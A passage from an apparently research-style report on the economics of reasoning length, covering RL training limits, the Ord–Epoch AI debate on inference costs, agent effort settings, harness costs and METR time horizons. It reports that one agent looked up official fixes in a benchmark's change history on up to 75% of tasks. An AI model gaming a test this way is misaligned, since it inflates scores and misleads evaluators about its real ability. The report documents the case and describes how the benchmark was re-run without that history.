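Khatri and colleagues list length penalties among the choices that mainly affect efficiency and hardly change the ceiling. The penalty they tested was mild, so this may not hold for training that aims to make models concise. The penalty applied only to correct rollouts longer than 12,000 tokens, and rose from 0 at that length to 1 at 14,000. A correct rollout of 6,000 tokens received no penalty, so the model had no direct incentive to shorten it to 3,000.

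The test also compared two ways of controlling very long traces. ScaleRL normally interrupts the model at a random point between 10,000 and 12,000 tokens, tells it that time is up, and makes it answer. Replacing these interruptions with the penalty didn't improve performance, and A stayed within the margin of error. The test therefore provides little evidence about the stronger penalties in the experiments on single answers, where some penalties lowered accuracy on hard problems.

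The test of longer limits is more informative. Khatri and colleagues trained the same model with limits of 14,000 and 32,000 tokens:

| Limit on each rollout | Ceiling A | C_mid (GPU-hours) | B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14,000 tokens | 0.610 | 2,542 | 1.92 |
| 32,000 tokens | 0.645 | 11,272 | 1.89 |

The longer limit raised the ceiling by 3.5 points, but the model needed more than four times as much training to make half of its gain. The longer-limit run also ended up doing better on AIME 2024. Khatri and colleagues call long traces in training "a ceiling-raising knob". The difference in the ceiling (A) is not far above their 0.02 margin, and it could shrink if both runs were repeated.

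The result doesn't necessarily count against short traces, because a limit on length is different from the length a model needs. A low limit cuts off attempts at hard problems, so the model gets no reward for longer solutions and can't learn them. If the model needed half as many tokens for the same reasoning, a solution that used to take 24,000 tokens would take 12,000 and fit under the 14,000-token limit. The developer might then get some of the higher ceiling without the slower training. A penalty that makes the model give up on long solutions might instead lower the ceiling, much as a tighter limit does. Both changes would shorten the average trace, so developers would need to compare the fitted ceilings to tell them apart.

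Cut-off rollouts can also make training unstable. Khatri and colleagues found that with batches of 768, training typically deteriorated once 10% to 15% of rollouts hit the length limit, and didn't recover without intervention. Their early recipe broke down for this reason after about 3,500 GPU-hours. In the ScaleRL runs with the same model, the share of cut-off rollouts stayed below 5% for over 90% of training. A model that wastes fewer tokens should hit the limit less often, which might let a run continue for longer.

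Developers can also change the limit during a run. DeepScaleR, the small model whose traces later experiments shortened, trained with a limit of 8,000 tokens, then 16,000, then 24,000. Gholipour and colleagues list about an 18-fold reduction in compute, while the model's score on AIME 2024 rose from 28.8% to 43.1%. This fits the ScaleRL curves, where the short limit is better early in training and the long one is better later.

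Khatri and colleagues warn that a method that looks better in a small run can be worse in a large one. A length penalty could easily be such a method. If a researcher stopped both runs in the table after 5,000 GPU-hours, the short-limit run would have made 79% of its eventual gain and the long-limit run 18%, and the short-limit run would look much better despite its lower ceiling.

### Ord's reading of the o1 chart

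Toby Ord, of the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, argues that reinforcement learning improves models mostly by teaching them to make good use of longer outputs, so anyone who wants the improvement has to pay for those outputs on every task. He also argues that adding more reinforcement learning gives poor returns. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) sets out his case and replies to it.

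The second claim is based on OpenAI's o1 chart of AIME scores. The score rises from about 20% to 80% with 100 times as much test-time compute, but only from about 33% to 66% with 100 times as much reinforcement learning.

The slope for training is therefore about half the slope for use. Going from 20% to 80% takes a 100-fold increase in compute for use, which is two tenfold steps. At half the slope, it takes four steps, or a 10,000-fold increase in training compute. This estimate is sensitive to small differences in reading the chart. If the score rises by exactly 33 points per 100-fold increase in training compute, a 60-point gain takes about 3.6 tenfold steps, or roughly a 4,300-fold increase. According to Epoch AI, Ord also compared o1 with o3, and o3 with GPT-5, and the results were broadly consistent with his estimate.

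Given these slopes, shorter traces help more when the model is used than when it is trained. Halving the tokens per answer adds about 9 points at a fixed budget, as calculated in the theory section. Making a training run 1.83 times faster adds about 4 points (16.5 × log₁₀ 1.83). A developer might get both gains if the shorter traces do not reduce accuracy.

Epoch AI agrees that harder tasks often need more steps, and that more reinforcement learning doesn't seem to fit more of those steps into a single pass through the network. But it considers the evidence for the 10,000-fold figure weak, because OpenAI removed the numbers from the compute axes, the panels have few points, and details that outsiders can't see could change the slopes.

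Epoch AI also expects training methods to have improved since o1. It points to ScaleRL, whose curve was more than twice as steep as GRPO's on comparable tests, although at much smaller scales than OpenAI's runs. If the training slope in the o1 chart doubled, the increase in training compute needed to go from 20% to 80% would fall from 10,000-fold to 100-fold. OpenAI had little reason to economise at first, because reinforcement learning was a small part of the cost of training. Epoch AI adds that the cost of reaching a fixed score falls quickly, so long outputs may not stay expensive.

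The 10,000-fold figure may also be unreliable because it extends a straight line far beyond the chart. In the ScaleRL experiments, Khatri and colleagues found that scores follow an S-shaped curve, which is close to a straight line only in the middle. When they fitted a power law to half of their longest run, it predicted an eventual success rate of 100%, but the actual curve levelled off near 65%. If the o1 chart shows the middle of a similar curve, even 10,000 times as much training might not reach 80% with the same recipe. A better recipe could also reach 80% with far less training.

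The evidence that reinforcement learning works mainly through longer outputs is mixed. Responses grew tenfold in the run that He and colleagues describe, and Zhang and colleagues say that better performance often comes with longer responses. But Li and colleagues' small model became more accurate while writing shorter traces, even when trained without a length penalty. The looped models of Williams and Tureci also improved as their responses shrank. These were small models, and Li and colleagues' model began with long traces, so it may have had much waste to remove. Reinforcement learning can evidently both remove waste and teach a model to use more steps. Ord's argument applies to the extra steps, which a developer risks losing by penalising length too heavily.

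The saving also depends on how much of the training compute goes to reinforcement learning. Ord (2025), in *Inference Scaling and AI Governance*, cites a report that xAI trained Grok 4 using roughly as much compute for reinforcement learning as for pre-training (the earlier stage, in which a model learns to predict text). With an equal split, making reinforcement learning 1.83 times faster would cut total training compute by about 23%. If reinforcement learning were only 10% of the total, the cut would be under 5%.

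### More experiments and cheaper training data

A developer can also use the saved compute for other experiments instead of a longer run. In the ScaleRL study, an early test of one design choice took about 4,000 GPU-hours. At that rate, 100,000 GPU-hours is enough for 25 tests. If shorter traces made each test 1.67 times faster, it would be enough for about 41.

Some of those tests could find changes that raise the ceiling, as the more precise last layer did. That improvement doesn't depend on trace length, so it would remain if the developer later let the model write long traces again. Saving tokens could therefore lead to a higher ceiling, though it's hard to estimate how often. Researchers also need ideas worth testing and time to interpret the results, so 1.67 times as many experiments probably wouldn't produce 1.67 times as many discoveries. The ScaleRL results suggest diminishing returns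 too, since most single changes to the finished recipe hardly affected its ceiling.

Shorter traces could also make generated training data cheaper. A developer can let a model use far more compute than usual on a problem, keep the good solutions, and train a model on them. Ord discusses a possible form of self-improvement in which this process repeats and each new model produces the data for the next. He cites reports that OpenAI may have trained o3 on data from many runs of o1, but OpenAI hasn't published enough to show how much this contributed. Epoch AI describes a more familiar use, in which small models learn to imitate a larger model's reasoning traces. That mostly makes existing abilities cheaper, but training the next leading model on the data could extend them.

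If a model's traces average L tokens and it solves a problem with probability p, each correct solution takes an average of 1/p attempts, or L/p tokens. A model that solves a hard problem 5% of the time with 20,000 tokens per attempt therefore uses 400,000 tokens per correct solution. Halving the trace length lowers this to 200,000 if the success rate stays the same. If the success rate falls to 2.5%, the total is back at 400,000, and if it falls to 1%, the total rises to a million.

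A shortened model's average accuracy is a poor guide to its value as a source of training data. The most useful new solutions are for problems that the model being trained rarely solves, and in the experiments on single answers, accuracy usually fell first on hard problems. A developer could use the shortened model to solve easier problems and keep long traces for the hardest ones. This would reduce the saving but preserve the data most likely to improve the next model.

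## Agent experiments: does less reasoning per step allow longer tasks?

An agent may call its model dozens of times on a single task. If the model wrote less at each step, the agent might take more steps before running out of money, time or context. Experiments give this idea only limited support. Cost usually depends more on the number of calls than on the amount of reasoning in each one, and an agent that reasons less sometimes makes more calls.

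### Each call rereads the history

A language model remembers nothing between calls. The software that runs the agent, called a harness, therefore sends the history again each time, including the instructions, the model's earlier messages and the results of its tool calls. Suppose the instructions take s tokens and each call adds a tokens to the history. Over n calls, the model reads

input = n × s + a × n(n − 1) / 2

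The second term grows roughly with the square of the number of calls. The table uses invented figures, with s = 2,000 and a = 1,000. Of the 1,000 tokens that each call adds, 400 are reasoning. The last column shows the effect of halving that reasoning to 200 tokens.

| Calls | Input tokens | Input tokens with half the reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| 15 | 135,000 | 114,000 |
| 30 | 495,000 | 408,000 |
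| 60 | 1,890,000 | 1,536,000 |

Halving the reasoning cuts the input by less than a fifth, while halving the number of calls from 30 to 15 cuts it by almost three quarters.

Real agents can come close to this pattern. In *What Effort Level Should I Choose?*, Sun, Kwon and colleagues (2026) measured calls and charges for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on software-repair tasks that the model solved at every effort setting. The average number of calls rose from 14.7 at low effort to 28.4 at the highest setting they tested. If input grew with the square of the number of calls, it would rise about 3.7 times. Input charges rose about 3.5 times, from $0.17 to $0.60.

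The rule fails when the agent starts with a lot of material. *CLASHarness* (Lai, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on computer tasks that begin with about 13 screenshots. For Claude Opus 5, these screenshots take up about 63,000 tokens. If the model rereads them in each of its 11.9 calls, they account for about 750,000 of the 845,000 input tokens per task. Input on this test therefore grew almost in proportion to the number of calls.

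Discounts on stored input also weaken the effect. OpenAI charges a tenth of the normal input price when Astra rereads stored text. At that rate, rereading costs more than the first reading only after about 20 calls, not counting the instructions.

Shorter reasoning shrinks the history only if the harness keeps old reasoning in it, and some harnesses don't. *How Do AI Agents Waste Your Money?* (Zeng, Lu and colleagues, 2026) reports that old reasoning stayed in the history on the two tests where the researchers cut parts of Kimi K3's reasoning. Kimi K3 is an open model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI.

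An agent can make many more calls before its context window fills if the harness drops old reasoning. With a window of 200,000 tokens, the agent in the table can make 198 calls if the harness keeps old reasoning, or 247 if the agent reasons half as much. If the harness drops it, each call adds only 600 tokens, so the agent can make about 330 calls, and shortening the reasoning allows hardly any more.

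### Eight models at different effort settings

Sun and colleagues ran eight models on four tests and changed only the effort setting. Two of the tests, AIME and GPQA Diamond (198 graduate-level science questions), need a single model call per attempt. The other two are agent tests, consisting of all 89 command-line tasks in Terminal-Bench 2.1 and 44 software-repair tasks from SWE-Bench Pro.

On AIME, seven of the eight models did better at the highest setting tested than at their lowest reasoning setting. The agent results were less regular, as these Terminal-Bench scores for six of the models show:

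| Model | No reasoning | Low | High | Highest tested |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 39.3% | 49.4% | 62.9% | 70.8% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 60.7% | 65.2% | 74.2% | 74.2% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 66.3% | 76.4% | 85.4% | 82.0% |
| Kimi K3 | – | 77.5% | 80.9% | 73.0% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 65.2% | 56.2% | 64.0% | 69.7% |
| Inkling | 42.7% | 31.5% | 36.0% | 37.1% |

Each score has a margin of error of about ±10 points, so many of these differences could be due to chance. Luna's improvement of more than 20 points from the low setting to the highest is less likely to be.

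Models also sometimes failed tasks that they had solved at a lower effort setting, which the averages don't show. When Sol went from high effort to the highest setting tested, it solved five Terminal-Bench tasks it had previously failed, but failed eight it had previously solved. All eight models failed at least one Terminal-Bench task at their highest setting that they had solved at their lowest. The same thing happened on single-answer questions. When Inkling went from low to medium effort on GPQA, it got 21 more questions right but missed five it had answered correctly at low effort.

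These losses don't show that extra reasoning did harm, because Sun and colleagues ran each agent task only once per setting. If a model has a 50% chance on each of 20 tasks at both settings, it will lose five and gain five on average, even if effort has no effect. To check whether chance could explain the losses, they analysed published results from DeepSWE, a set of 113 long software tasks with four runs per setting. Claude Sonnet 5 gained seven tasks and lost 12 when its effort rose by one setting, with a task counted as lost only if all four runs failed. Overall, though, reversals occurred about as often as chance would produce.

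The extra cost is much clearer. On the SWE-Bench Pro tasks that Sol solved at every setting, the average cost per task rose from $0.27 at low effort to $1.24 at the highest setting. Input accounted for $0.43 of the $0.97 increase. On Terminal-Bench, the cost of tasks solved at every setting rose about 2.5 times for Sol and 3 times for Sonnet 5. In the most extreme case across the tests, the highest setting cost 42 times as much as the lowest.

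Sun and colleagues call reasoning effort a credence good, which is economists' term for something whose buyers can't tell how much of it they needed, even afterwards. A user can see that the agent fixed the bug but can't tell whether low effort would have fixed it too.

Agents used some of the extra effort to check their work. On Terminal-Bench tasks that Sonnet 5 passed at both low and high effort, it took nearly twice as many verification steps at high effort. Agents also used the extra effort to look up answers. The original SWE-Bench Pro tasks came with the software's change history, which could include the official fix. Sol read that fix on 16% of tasks at low effort and 75% at the highest setting.

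Sun and colleagues then removed that record and blocked most internet access. Sol, which had scored 61.4% at low effort and 77.3% at the highest setting, now scored 59.1% at both. Of the other seven models, five still did better at their highest reasoning setting than at their lowest, and two did worse.

SWE-Bench Pro also counts a run as failed if it costs more than $5, even if the repair works. The highest settings may have lost some points this way. A model that made the same repairs with fewer tokens could score higher by staying under the limit.

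### When less reasoning leads to more calls

Turning reasoning off can raise the cost of a task. On agent tasks that GPT-5.6 Luna solved at every setting, it averaged 5.4 calls at low effort and 21.5 with no reasoning, and the tasks cost 4.58 times as much with no reasoning as at low effort. Under the square rule, four times as many calls would multiply the input by up to 16. The input charge rose about 12-fold, from $0.0021 to $0.0258, which far outweighed the saving on reasoning tokens.

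Zeng and colleagues found something similar with Kimi K3. On two of their tests, the model wrote about 12 times as many tokens in its messages and tool calls with reasoning off as it did at low effort. Across all their tests, low effort used fewer tokens in total than no reasoning and succeeded slightly more often. Going from low to high effort raised the success rate from 69.7% to 78.4%, but going from high to maximum effort did not measurably improve it.

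At higher reasoning settings, Kimi K3 reasoned more per turn on both software repair and τ²-bench, which simulates customer service. It took more turns on software repair, but about the same number at every setting on τ²-bench. Shorter reasoning would therefore mainly reduce output on customer service tasks, but on software repair it might also reduce the number of calls, which is the larger reduction.

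At low effort, an agent can also waste tool calls on a fruitless search. In *ScrambleToolBench* (Toh, Majumder and colleagues, 2026), an agent has to find out what 28 tools with meaningless names do by trying them. In one condition, seven of the names switch to different tools after each task. In that condition, Sonnet 5 generated 13,274 tokens per solved task at low effort, 9,741 at medium and 11,652 at high, including tokens from failures. All eight of its failed runs at low effort reached the limit of 100 actions on a task. This is one model in one condition, though, and Gemini 3.1 Pro's token use per solved task hardly changed with effort.

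A better plan would have saved far more. Suppose the name that used to read files now checks the network. The agent can try the network checker's old name next, and keep going this way until it finds the file reader. The seven names form a ring, so finding any tool this way takes at most six extra calls. Toh and colleagues calculate that this method would average 4.25 extra calls per task. At high effort, Gemini 3.1 Pro used about 24 and Sonnet 5 about 32.

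Higher effort helped Sonnet 5 avoid some repeated searches but didn't make it follow the ring more often. The rate was 14.0% at low effort, 11.9% at medium and 14.1% at high, compared with 10.6% for random choice. If shortening traces also removed the reasoning that leads to a better plan, the loss could easily outweigh the savings.

### Starting low and trying again

Sun and colleagues suggest a rule for choosing reasoning effort. The agent first attempts the task at the lowest setting, and the result goes through an outside check. If the result fails, the agent starts again at the highest setting.

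They used the results of their earlier runs to calculate what this rule would have achieved. For every model and test, the rule matched or beat the success rate of always using the highest setting. On Terminal-Bench, Kimi K3's success rate rose from 73.0% to 84.3% while its cost fell by 30.5%. Sol's rose from 83.0% to 88.6%, and its cost fell by 17.4%. But DeepSeek V4 Flash became 88% more expensive, since the user pays for both attempts whenever the first one fails.

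The rule saves money only if low effort solves enough of the tasks. Suppose, for illustration, that a low-effort attempt costs $1, a high-effort one costs $4, and there are 100 tasks. Using high effort throughout costs $400. If low effort solves 60 tasks, the rule costs $260, made up of $100 for the first attempts and $160 to retry the other 40 at high effort. If low effort solves only 20, the rule costs $420.

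The rule also has the advantage of a second attempt. To measure how much that matters, Sun and colleagues compared three pairs of settings on DeepSWE, making the second attempt only if the first had failed. Each cell shows the success rate and the average cost per task:

| Model | Low, then low | Low, then extra high | Extra high, then extra high |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 2.8%, $0.03 | 57.1%, $0.31 | 70.6%, $0.43 |
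| GPT-5.6 Terra | 34.7%, $0.61 | 64.6%, $1.69 | 72.0%, $2.38 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 59.6%, $1.69 | 76.8%, $3.80 | 79.9%, $6.04 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 43.8%, $3.81 | 59.0%, $10.99 | 64.2%, $17.61 |

For Sol, starting low scores within about 3 points of two extra-high attempts and costs 37% less, so a user with a limited budget can spend the saving on more tasks. Two extra-high attempts at every task still get the best results, so the rule improves the score for a given budget without raising the highest score in the table.

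Luna can hardly do these long tasks at low effort. It also costs more per solved task at low effort, about $1.04 compared with $0.60 at extra high. The other three models cost less per solved task at low effort, but they solved far fewer tasks.

Like pass@k, the rule only helps users who can check the result. Letting the model choose its own effort based on the task description didn't reliably do better than choosing at random.

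### Short and long tasks under a step limit

Lai and colleagues built 600 tasks in which an agent receives conflicting information. For example, another agent reports that a software update is working while a dashboard shows that it is failing. The agent has to find out which is right and, usually, fix the problem. Most models had only 20 steps per task.

Lai and colleagues compared ten models at high effort and found that models that used more reasoning tokens passed fewer tasks (a correlation of −0.70). This is little evidence of what would happen if one model reasoned less, because weaker models may write more. When the same models went from low to high effort, five improved significantly, four showed no significant change, and one got much worse.

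Their results also separate tasks by length, measured by the number of steps in a reference solution. Short tasks take at most nine steps and long ones at least 12:

| Model | Short tasks, low effort | Short tasks, high effort | Long tasks, low effort | Long tasks, high effort |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 30.5% | 32.2% | 11.4% | 13.6% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 26.3% | 31.4% | 8.6% | 13.6% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 25.0% | 23.7% | 12.1% | 9.3% |
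| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 23.3% | 24.6% | 9.3% | 3.6% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 17.4% | 3.8% | 5.7% | 2.1% |
| Average of all ten models | 23.2% | 24.3% | 8.2% | 8.0% |

On average, high effort helped slightly on short tasks and not at all on long ones. Some models ran out of steps. Gemini 3.6 Flash reached the step limit on 2% of all tasks at low effort and 25% at high effort, and it scored lower on long tasks at high effort. When Lai and colleagues gave it 40 steps at high effort, its score on all tasks rose from 18.5% to 25.0%.

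In the most extreme case, Gemini 3.5 Flash at high effort reached the 20-step limit on 89% of tasks, often after repeating the same actions. Doubling the limit to 40 steps raised its overall score from 3.0% to 13.0%, close to the 13.5% it scored at low effort with 20 steps.

The results for the two Gemini models are the strongest evidence here that less reasoning lets an agent complete longer tasks, but they are still weak. Each long-task score has a standard error of about 2 points, and even the longest reference solution has only 18 steps. The benefit also seems to come from taking fewer steps, not from having more room in the context window. Sol, which rarely ran out of steps, did better on long tasks at high effort.

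Raising the step limit can help more than lowering reasoning effort. At high effort, the newer Gemini 3.8 Flash scored 12.8% with a limit of 20 steps, 29.2% with 40 and 30.7% with 60. It was still exploring when the 20-step limit stopped it. Raising the limit from 20 to 40 cut its cost per solved task from $4.44 to $3.50, even though it made more calls.

### Cutting repetition while the agent works

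Effort settings change an agent's plans and actions as well as the length of its reasoning. Zeng and colleagues shortened the reasoning more directly. While Kimi K3 worked, a second model marked passages in its reasoning that repeated known information or didn't advance the task. The system deleted them, and Kimi K3 chose its next action again based on the remaining reasoning.

| Reasoning removed | Software repair | MCP-Atlas (unfamiliar tools) |
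|---|---|---|
| None | 89.0% | 65.0% |
| Repetition and padding | 89.5% | 62.3% |
| All | 73.0% | 56.0% |

The method removed 41% of the reasoning on software repair and 46% on MCP-Atlas. It didn't save money, because Kimi K3 had already written the full reasoning and the second model used additional tokens. But the result shows that the agent can work from a much shorter record with little loss. A developer could try to train a model to write the shorter version from the start.

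Text that looks redundant can still matter early in a task. In a separate experiment, Zeng and colleagues deleted such text at a single point and let the agent continue. On MCP-Atlas, a cut after the first turn reduced the success rate from 75.3% to 65.6%. The agent failed nine tasks it had solved without the cut and solved no new ones. Later cuts made almost no difference on either test.

In the DeepSWE runs, input made up 69% to 91% of the cost and reasoning at most 15%. An agent that learned to write 41% less reasoning would therefore save at most about 6% of the cost directly, plus whatever it saved by not rereading the omitted reasoning.

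The time saving could be larger, because processing input takes much less time than generating tokens. On Lai and colleagues' tasks, reasoning made up 44% of the tokens Sol generated at high effort. Cutting 41% of that reasoning would remove 18% of the generated tokens and let the agent make about 22% more calls in the same generation time. Time spent waiting for tools would reduce the gain.

Sun and colleagues estimated the cost of the time users spend waiting. For Sol at the highest setting on SWE-Bench Pro, the cost per task rises from $1.24 to $4.62 if the user's time is worth $33.54 an hour, the average US wage. That implies about six minutes of waiting per task. The estimate assumes that the user does nothing else while waiting, so it is probably too high for anyone who runs agents in the background.

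### How the harness handles context

The harness can affect an agent's score more than any of these cuts in reasoning. ARC-AGI-3 tests agents in interactive environments, all of which people can solve. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize Foundation, September 2026) reports that Astra scored 62.7% with the foundation's standard harness and 99.9% with one that uses context-management features designed by OpenAI.

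The foundation uses the 62.7% score for comparisons with other models. The 37-point gap shows how much an existing model's score can depend on the system around it. But the two scores don't isolate the feature that made the difference, and neither comes from a version of Astra with shorter traces, so they aren't enough to determine whether context handling matters more than brevity in general.

Toh and colleagues ran a better-controlled test of one kind of context management. They gave four models permanent notes about their tools and past solutions, which the models could update as they worked. In the hardest condition, which combined changing tool names, random failures and strict step limits, Gemini 3.1 Pro completed 50% of its runs with the notes and 20% without. The average gain across the four models was 9 points. But notes can also preserve mistakes. When only the tool names changed,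 Claude Sonnet 4.5 called outdated names slightly more often with notes than without.

The harness also affects how much a model writes. Zeng and colleagues ran Kimi K3 in several harnesses with the same tasks and effort setting, and it produced over four times as much reasoning in one as in another. Some harnesses started software tasks in the wrong Python environment, which led to errors and repeated attempts. Fixing such a fault removes whole calls, and the model no longer has to reread what those calls added to the history.

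### The longest task an agent can finish

None of these studies shortened a model's traces, let it use the saved tokens for more steps, and measured whether it could then finish longer tasks. The closest results conflict. Gemini 3.6 Flash did better on long tasks at low effort than at higher effort when it was limited to 20 steps. But in Toh and colleagues' runs of five tasks with changing tool names, Gemini 3.1 Pro solved an average of 1.25 tasks per run at low effort and 4.90 at high effort. At low effort, it gave up long before the action limit.

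In AISI's cybersecurity results, the time horizon grew roughly as the 0.65 power of the token budget. At that rate, if 41% less reasoning cut an agent's cost by 6%, the user could afford about 7% more work, and the horizon would grow by about 4%, from 14 hours to about 14.6. This rough estimate combines different models and tasks, assumes that the shorter reasoning is just as good, and leaves out the saving on rereading. The gain could be larger for an agent that keeps all its reasoning in the history and runs short of context, like the one in the invented example, which could make 25% more calls.

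A direct test would compare a model's time horizon with that of a version trained to write shorter reasoning traces, using the same harness. Researchers would run both under a tight limit on context or time, and again under a much looser one, to see whether any gain came with worse performance on the hardest tasks.

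## Observed progress at the frontier: how much came from spending more tokens

Without a direct test on a leading model, the closest substitute is the record of released models. If those models improved mainly by using more tokens per task, saving tokens should make some of the same improvement possible. If they improved while using the same number of tokens, token savings probably matter less for what the best models can do.

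### What an hour of an agent's work costs

METR's headline time horizons don't account for cost. To find the longest tasks a model can do, METR lets it run until its performance stops improving, and sometimes well beyond that. The total cost can therefore be many times what the model needed to reach its best performance.

In December 2025, Ord's *Are the Costs of AI Agents Also Rising Exponentially?* estimated the missing cost from a chart that METR released with its evaluation of GPT-5. The chart shows each model's 50% time horizon at different levels of spending per task. Ord divides the spending by the horizon to get an hourly cost. For example, a model that needs $30 per task to reach a three-hour horizon costs $10 for each hour that a skilled person would need.

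Both axes of the chart are logarithmic, so points with the same hourly cost lie on a straight line with a slope of 1, because doubling both the spending and the horizon leaves the hourly cost unchanged. For each model, Ord drew the cheapest of these lines that touches the model's curve. The model's hourly cost is lowest at the point of contact, which he calls the sweet spot. Beyond it, the horizon grows more slowly than the spending.

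Ord also marked a saturation point, where the slope has fallen to a tenth of its value at the sweet spot. At saturation, spending 10% more lengthens the horizon by only 1%. He says the choice of a tenth is somewhat arbitrary.

| | Lowest hourly cost | Hourly cost for longer tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Human software engineer | $120 | about the same |
| Claude Sonnet 3.5 | $0.40 | – |
| Grok 4 | $0.40 | $13 at the start of its final plateau |
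| GPT-5 | – | $13 for 45-minute tasks, $120 for two-hour tasks |
| o3 | $40 | $350 for 1.5-hour tasks, its full horizon |

Models with longer horizons tended to have higher hourly costs, both at their sweet spots and at their saturation points. Ord finds moderate evidence that hourly costs are rising exponentially. If so, part of the trend in METR's horizons comes from spending that users couldn't sustain, and practical uses of agents will fall further behind the reported horizons.

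The GPT-5 figures also show how the horizon grows with spending. A 45-minute task at $13 per hour costs about $10, and a two-hour task at $120 per hour costs $240, so spending about 25 times as much made the horizon 2.7 times as long. If a power law holds between these points, its exponent is about 0.3, and halving the cost of the same work would lengthen the horizon at a fixed budget by a factor of about 1.24. That is a real gain, but much smaller than the factor of 1.6 from AISI's cybersecurity tasks.

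Ord is cautious about the prices because METR's page suggests that the costs for OpenAI's reasoning models were estimates based on o1, an older model. The true costs could be several times lower, which matters a lot because the highest figures in the table all belong to OpenAI models. Outside OpenAI, Grok 4 has the same lowest hourly cost as Sonnet 3.5 but can do considerably longer tasks. Ord adds that the chart covers few models, that some curves jump at the end because the model did not give its answer until the last moment, and that he did not plot hourly cost against release date or fit trend lines.

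METR's chart also inflates the hourly figures because its axis shows a spending limit rather than actual spending. METR counts any attempt that hasn't finished within the limit as a failure. Suppose, using invented figures, that raising the limit from $5 to $20 lengthens a model's horizon from 1.5 hours to 2 because the model now finishes some eight-hour tasks. It may still finish a typical two-hour task for $3. Dividing the $20 limit by the two-hour horizon gives $10 per hour, but the typical two-hour task costs $1.50 per hour.

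This weakens the claim that agents already cost nearly as much as people. It doesn't affect the estimate of the gain from a saving, because that estimate compares one spending limit with another.

### Cost as a share of human cost

In February 2026, the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt objected that longer tasks take more work for people too. Epoch AI makes the same point in its reply to Ord and credits Greenblatt. On this view, the agent's cost should be measured as a share of what a person would cost for the same task, so a rising cost per task is not a concern if the tasks have grown in proportion.

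An invented example shows the difference, with people again at $120 per hour:

| | Task length | Agent's cost | Person's cost | Agent's share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old model | 1 hour | $6 | $120 | 5% |
| New model, first case | 8 hours | $48 | $960 | 5% |
| New model, second case | 8 hours | $480 | $960 | 50% |

Spending per task rises in both cases. In the first, developers could repeat the improvement many times without making agents less competitive with people. In the second, spending has risen tenfold as a share of the human cost, and one more doubling would make the two equal. Greenblatt would count only the second as progress from spending more on test-time compute. He suspects progress in 2025 was mostly like the first case, with exceptions such as the systems that won gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad.

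His curves are illustrations with made-up data. They explain what would count as evidence, but they can't show which case real models followed.

Ord's hourly cost is the share of human cost multiplied by $120, so Ord and Greenblatt are measuring much the same thing. Ord thinks this number is rising as models improve, while Greenblatt thinks it has mostly stayed level. Ord's own figures are compatible with Greenblatt's view. Grok 4 costs $13 per hour at the start of its plateau, about 11% of the human rate, and correcting for the spending limits would lower that further.

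Researchers could settle this by running successive leading models on the same tasks with the same harness and recording what each model spent on tasks near its own horizon, including failed attempts. They would then cap spending on each task at, say, 5% of the human cost and measure how fast the horizon grows. If it grows about as fast as it does without the cap, the improvement doesn't depend on spending a larger share of the human cost. If it hardly grows, Ord is right that the improvement does depend on this.

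The value of shorter reasoning depends on how the cost of agents compares with the cost of people. If agents cost a few per cent of what people cost, users can afford more tokens whenever more tokens help, so a saving mostly lowers their bills. If agents cost about as much as people at the top of their range, the human wage limits spending, because few users would pay more for the agent. On Ord's figures, GPT-5 costs as much as a person at two hours. Halving its costs would move that point to about 2.7 hours if the exponent of 0.3 still held beyond two hours, and to less if the curve flattens.

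### Agents and people on the same budget

METR (2026) has proposed the expenditure horizon, a measure that directly compares agents and people on problems with a continuous score, such as making a program faster. Researchers plot improvement against total spending for an agent and for people, and the horizon is the budget at which the two curves cross. The agent achieves more than people do below that budget and less above it.

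The first test used the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible. METR estimated from interviews with two prolific contributors that a further 1% improvement takes about 16 hours of human work, or roughly $2,500. It then had agents work on a version from March 2026 that trained in about 86 seconds.

The apparent progress of GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 disappeared when METR repeated the measurements. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* reports that GPT-5.5 improved the speed by about 1% and Claude Opus 4.8 by about 1.5%, and that all the runs had a budget of up to $10,000. The newer models therefore did not succeed by spending more than the older ones were allowed. METR puts the expenditure horizons between $0 and $3,000. Six runs on one problem can't establish a trend, but they fit Greenblatt's view better than Ord's.

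Experiments on rented chips accounted for 70% to 90% of the cost of most runs in this test, leaving at most 30% for tokens. Halving the tokens would therefore cut the cost of those runs by at most 15%. METR thinks its harness was wasteful and that a better one could achieve the same improvements for much less money. However, it doesn't expect a better harness to change the expenditure horizons dramatically or to raise the largest speed-up the agents reached, as the curves had already reached a plateau.

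METR explains the flattening by supposing that an agent can find only certain kinds of improvement. It finds these quickly and then has none left, and running it again doesn't help. People find improvements more slowly but keep finding them. If that is right, the agents lacked ideas, and a bigger token budget would do little to make up for that.

### The same FrontierMath score for fewer tokens

Ord's chart includes only models that were among the best when they came out. Epoch AI objects that this misses how much cheaper a given level of performance later becomes.

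Its main example is FrontierMath. In April 2025, OpenAI's o4-mini at high effort scored roughly 27% on the test using about 43 million output tokens. In December 2025, GPT-5.2 at low effort reached about the same score with 5 million. That is 8.6 times fewer tokens, but Epoch AI estimates that the cost fell only about threefold. The price per token must therefore have risen by a factor of about 2.9 (8.6 divided by 3), which offset much of the saving from using fewer tokens.

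The most likely reason is that GPT-5.2 is larger than o4-mini, which OpenAI sold as a small model. Larger models cost more per token but may need fewer written steps. Epoch AI notes that models have been getting better at problems they must solve in a single pass through the network, without writing out any steps, and that this may require larger models. GPT-5.2 may do internally some of the reasoning that o4-mini wrote out, though this still takes computation.

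A threefold fall in eight months is about fivefold over a year, at the low end of Epoch AI's estimate that the cost of a fixed level of capability falls 5- to 10-fold a year. At a tenfold rate, a task that costs $50,000 when a model first manages it would cost $5,000 a year later and $500 after two years. Besides shorter traces, the causes Epoch AI lists include better chips, software that generates tokens more cheaply, and small models trained to imitate larger ones. It warns that these small models tend to do better on tests than in practice, so the fall in cost may be partly an illusion.

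These figures support the view that efficiency makes existing abilities cheaper. They don't show what happened at the top of the range, because Epoch AI chose a score that both models could reach.

### Falling prices and rising bills

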